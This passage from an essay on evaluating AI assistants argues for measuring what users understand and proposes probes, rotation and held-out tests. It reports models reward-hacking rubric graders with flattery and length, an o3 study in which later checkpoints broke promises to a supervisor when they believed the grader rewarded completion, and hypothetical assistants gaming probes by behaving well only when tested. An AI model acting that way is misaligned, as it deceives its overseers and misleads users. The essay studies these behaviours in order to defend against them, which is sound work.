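People who used models did worse on this question than those who didn't, and were no better at choosing where to seek care. Some left out important symptoms. Others received a correct suggestion along with several wrong ones and couldn't tell which was right, since only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were relevant.

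Grading the models' answers to the full scenario with a rubric would have missed both problems. With a rubric for the whole conversation, graders could have penalized a model for not asking about symptoms, but they couldn't have learned what people concluded from the conversation. Neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted the results well. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, and newer ones may question users better. Finding out would require testing people.

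Rubrics are the better choice when the reply is itself the product, such as a contract clause that a lawyer will check. If users must act on what they read, the developer needs evidence that replies scoring high on the rubric leave people better informed. The developer could collect that evidence from a few hundred users and keep the criteria that predict understanding. The factual criteria would also be useful for the gate.

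### Users who only want an answer

One expert in Ma and colleagues' study handed his work to several AI agents and explained, "I don't verify thousands of lines of code." He may have judged his own needs correctly. If so, an assistant that insisted on teaching him would waste his time, and training that rewarded only users' understanding would encourage it to do so.

A developer could let users choose between getting an answer and learning the reasoning, and use a rubric to score the conversations where they only want an answer. Users would have to choose before the conversation starts, because otherwise the assistant could steer struggling users towards the answer option and keep only strong learners in its average learning score. For the same reason, that average should include people who chose to learn and gave up halfway.

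Users don't always do what they say they want to do. In Ma and colleagues' study, seven of the twelve novices were less involved in the work than they had said they would be. So a novice who chooses to learn may still prefer a finished product when the deadline approaches. Users should be able to change their minds, and the developer should record how often each assistant's users do so.

Some decisions require a minimum of understanding, whatever the user prefers. Before an operation, a patient needs to know the main risks, even if they would rather leave the rest to the surgeon. The assistant can state those risks briefly, and the probe for such patients can cover only those risks.

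### Consent and the burden of tests

A probe takes time, and it may embarrass people who thought they had understood. Their answers can also reveal their health, priorities and politics. Developers should ask permission first, explain that the probe is meant to evaluate the assistant rather than the user, and make it easy to skip. Agreeing to answer questions shouldn't automatically give the company permission to train on the answers. Users who decline should get the same help as everyone else.

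Testing one conversation in twenty would mean about one test a fortnight for a person who has ten conversations a week. A limit of, say, one test a month would keep heavy users from being tested too often. Paid volunteers could take more tests, but few of them will be facing knee surgery, and they may not try as hard to understand advice they don't need.

People who agree to be tested will differ from those who don't, so the developer should randomly assign assistants to people after they agree. That makes the comparison fair within this group, though the results may not hold for everyone else. Uneven dropout could still bias the comparison, as it can with hindsight ratings. These arrangements are proposals, and none of the studies above tested them on a deployed assistant.

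### Why a fixed probe wears out

The longer a model trains on one set of criteria, the less reliable its score becomes. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific rubrics. They regularly had a stronger judge, not used in training, grade the models' answers to other questions. On the medical questions, the scores from this judge and the training judge both rose at first. After about 240 of 600 steps, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's kept rising to 72%.

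An understanding-based reward would prevent some kinds of reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length among the ways models exploit graders. An assistant doesn't help the user pass a test by calling its own explanation clear, but doing so could still raise its score if the reward comes from a model that predicts the test result from the conversation alone.

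A model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) studied this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The researchers further trained one copy of each version on invented documents claiming that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents claiming the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

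| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed would be rewarded. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that serves the grader behaves like one that serves the developer, so training rewards both equally. An assistant that serves the grader might explain rent control well when it expected a probe and go back to pleasing users when it didn't.

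The experiments covered coding tasks, not conversations with people seeking advice, and the effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate it with the open model Olmo 3.

### Rotating probes and a held-out test

Yang and colleagues tested a simple way to make criteria harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30 to 50% of them at each training step. On scientific questions, this reduced the decline in their largest model's score from the stronger judge but didn't stop it. The score fell 21.5 points from its peak with a fixed rubric, and 18.0 or 16.4 points when they ignored some criteria, depending on how many.

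The researchers applied the same criteria to every reply to a question, and users of two competing replies should similarly get the same probe. The researchers also found it helped to drop similar criteria together. If three criteria express one requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped independently, the requirement disappears only 12.5% of the time. Likewise, three revised rent-control proposals that all depend on the supply of flats count as one probe.

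Rotation has a possible drawback. *Physics of RL*, which uses a simplified mathematical model, hypothesizes that more varied training makes models more likely to reason about reward itself, because guessing what the grader will reward works on every task. Developers could check whether varied probes have this effect by using the method Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

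| Safeguard | What it should prevent | How far researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating probes | Teaching to one test | As a training method for rubrics, not for tests of users |
| Choosing whom to probe after the conversation | Teaching only when a test seems likely | Proposal |
| Retraining the predictor on new results | Exploiting an outdated predictor | In training, with a language model as the expert |
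| A held-out human test | Hidden loss of understanding | With a stronger model as judge; with people, a proposal |

The held-out test matters most because it can reveal gaming that nobody anticipated. Different people should write its questions, real users should answer them, and neither the questions nor the results should enter training. If the training score rises while the held-out score falls, the developer should stop and return to an earlier version. Ye and Benton found over-optimization hard to reverse, so the developer has to run the test often enough to catch it early.

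Using the held-out test to choose between versions also gradually makes it less reliable. With 392 people per version, chance alone would put the highest-scoring of 20 equally good versions about 0.024 above their true average. To find out how well the chosen version does, a developer has to test it again on new people.
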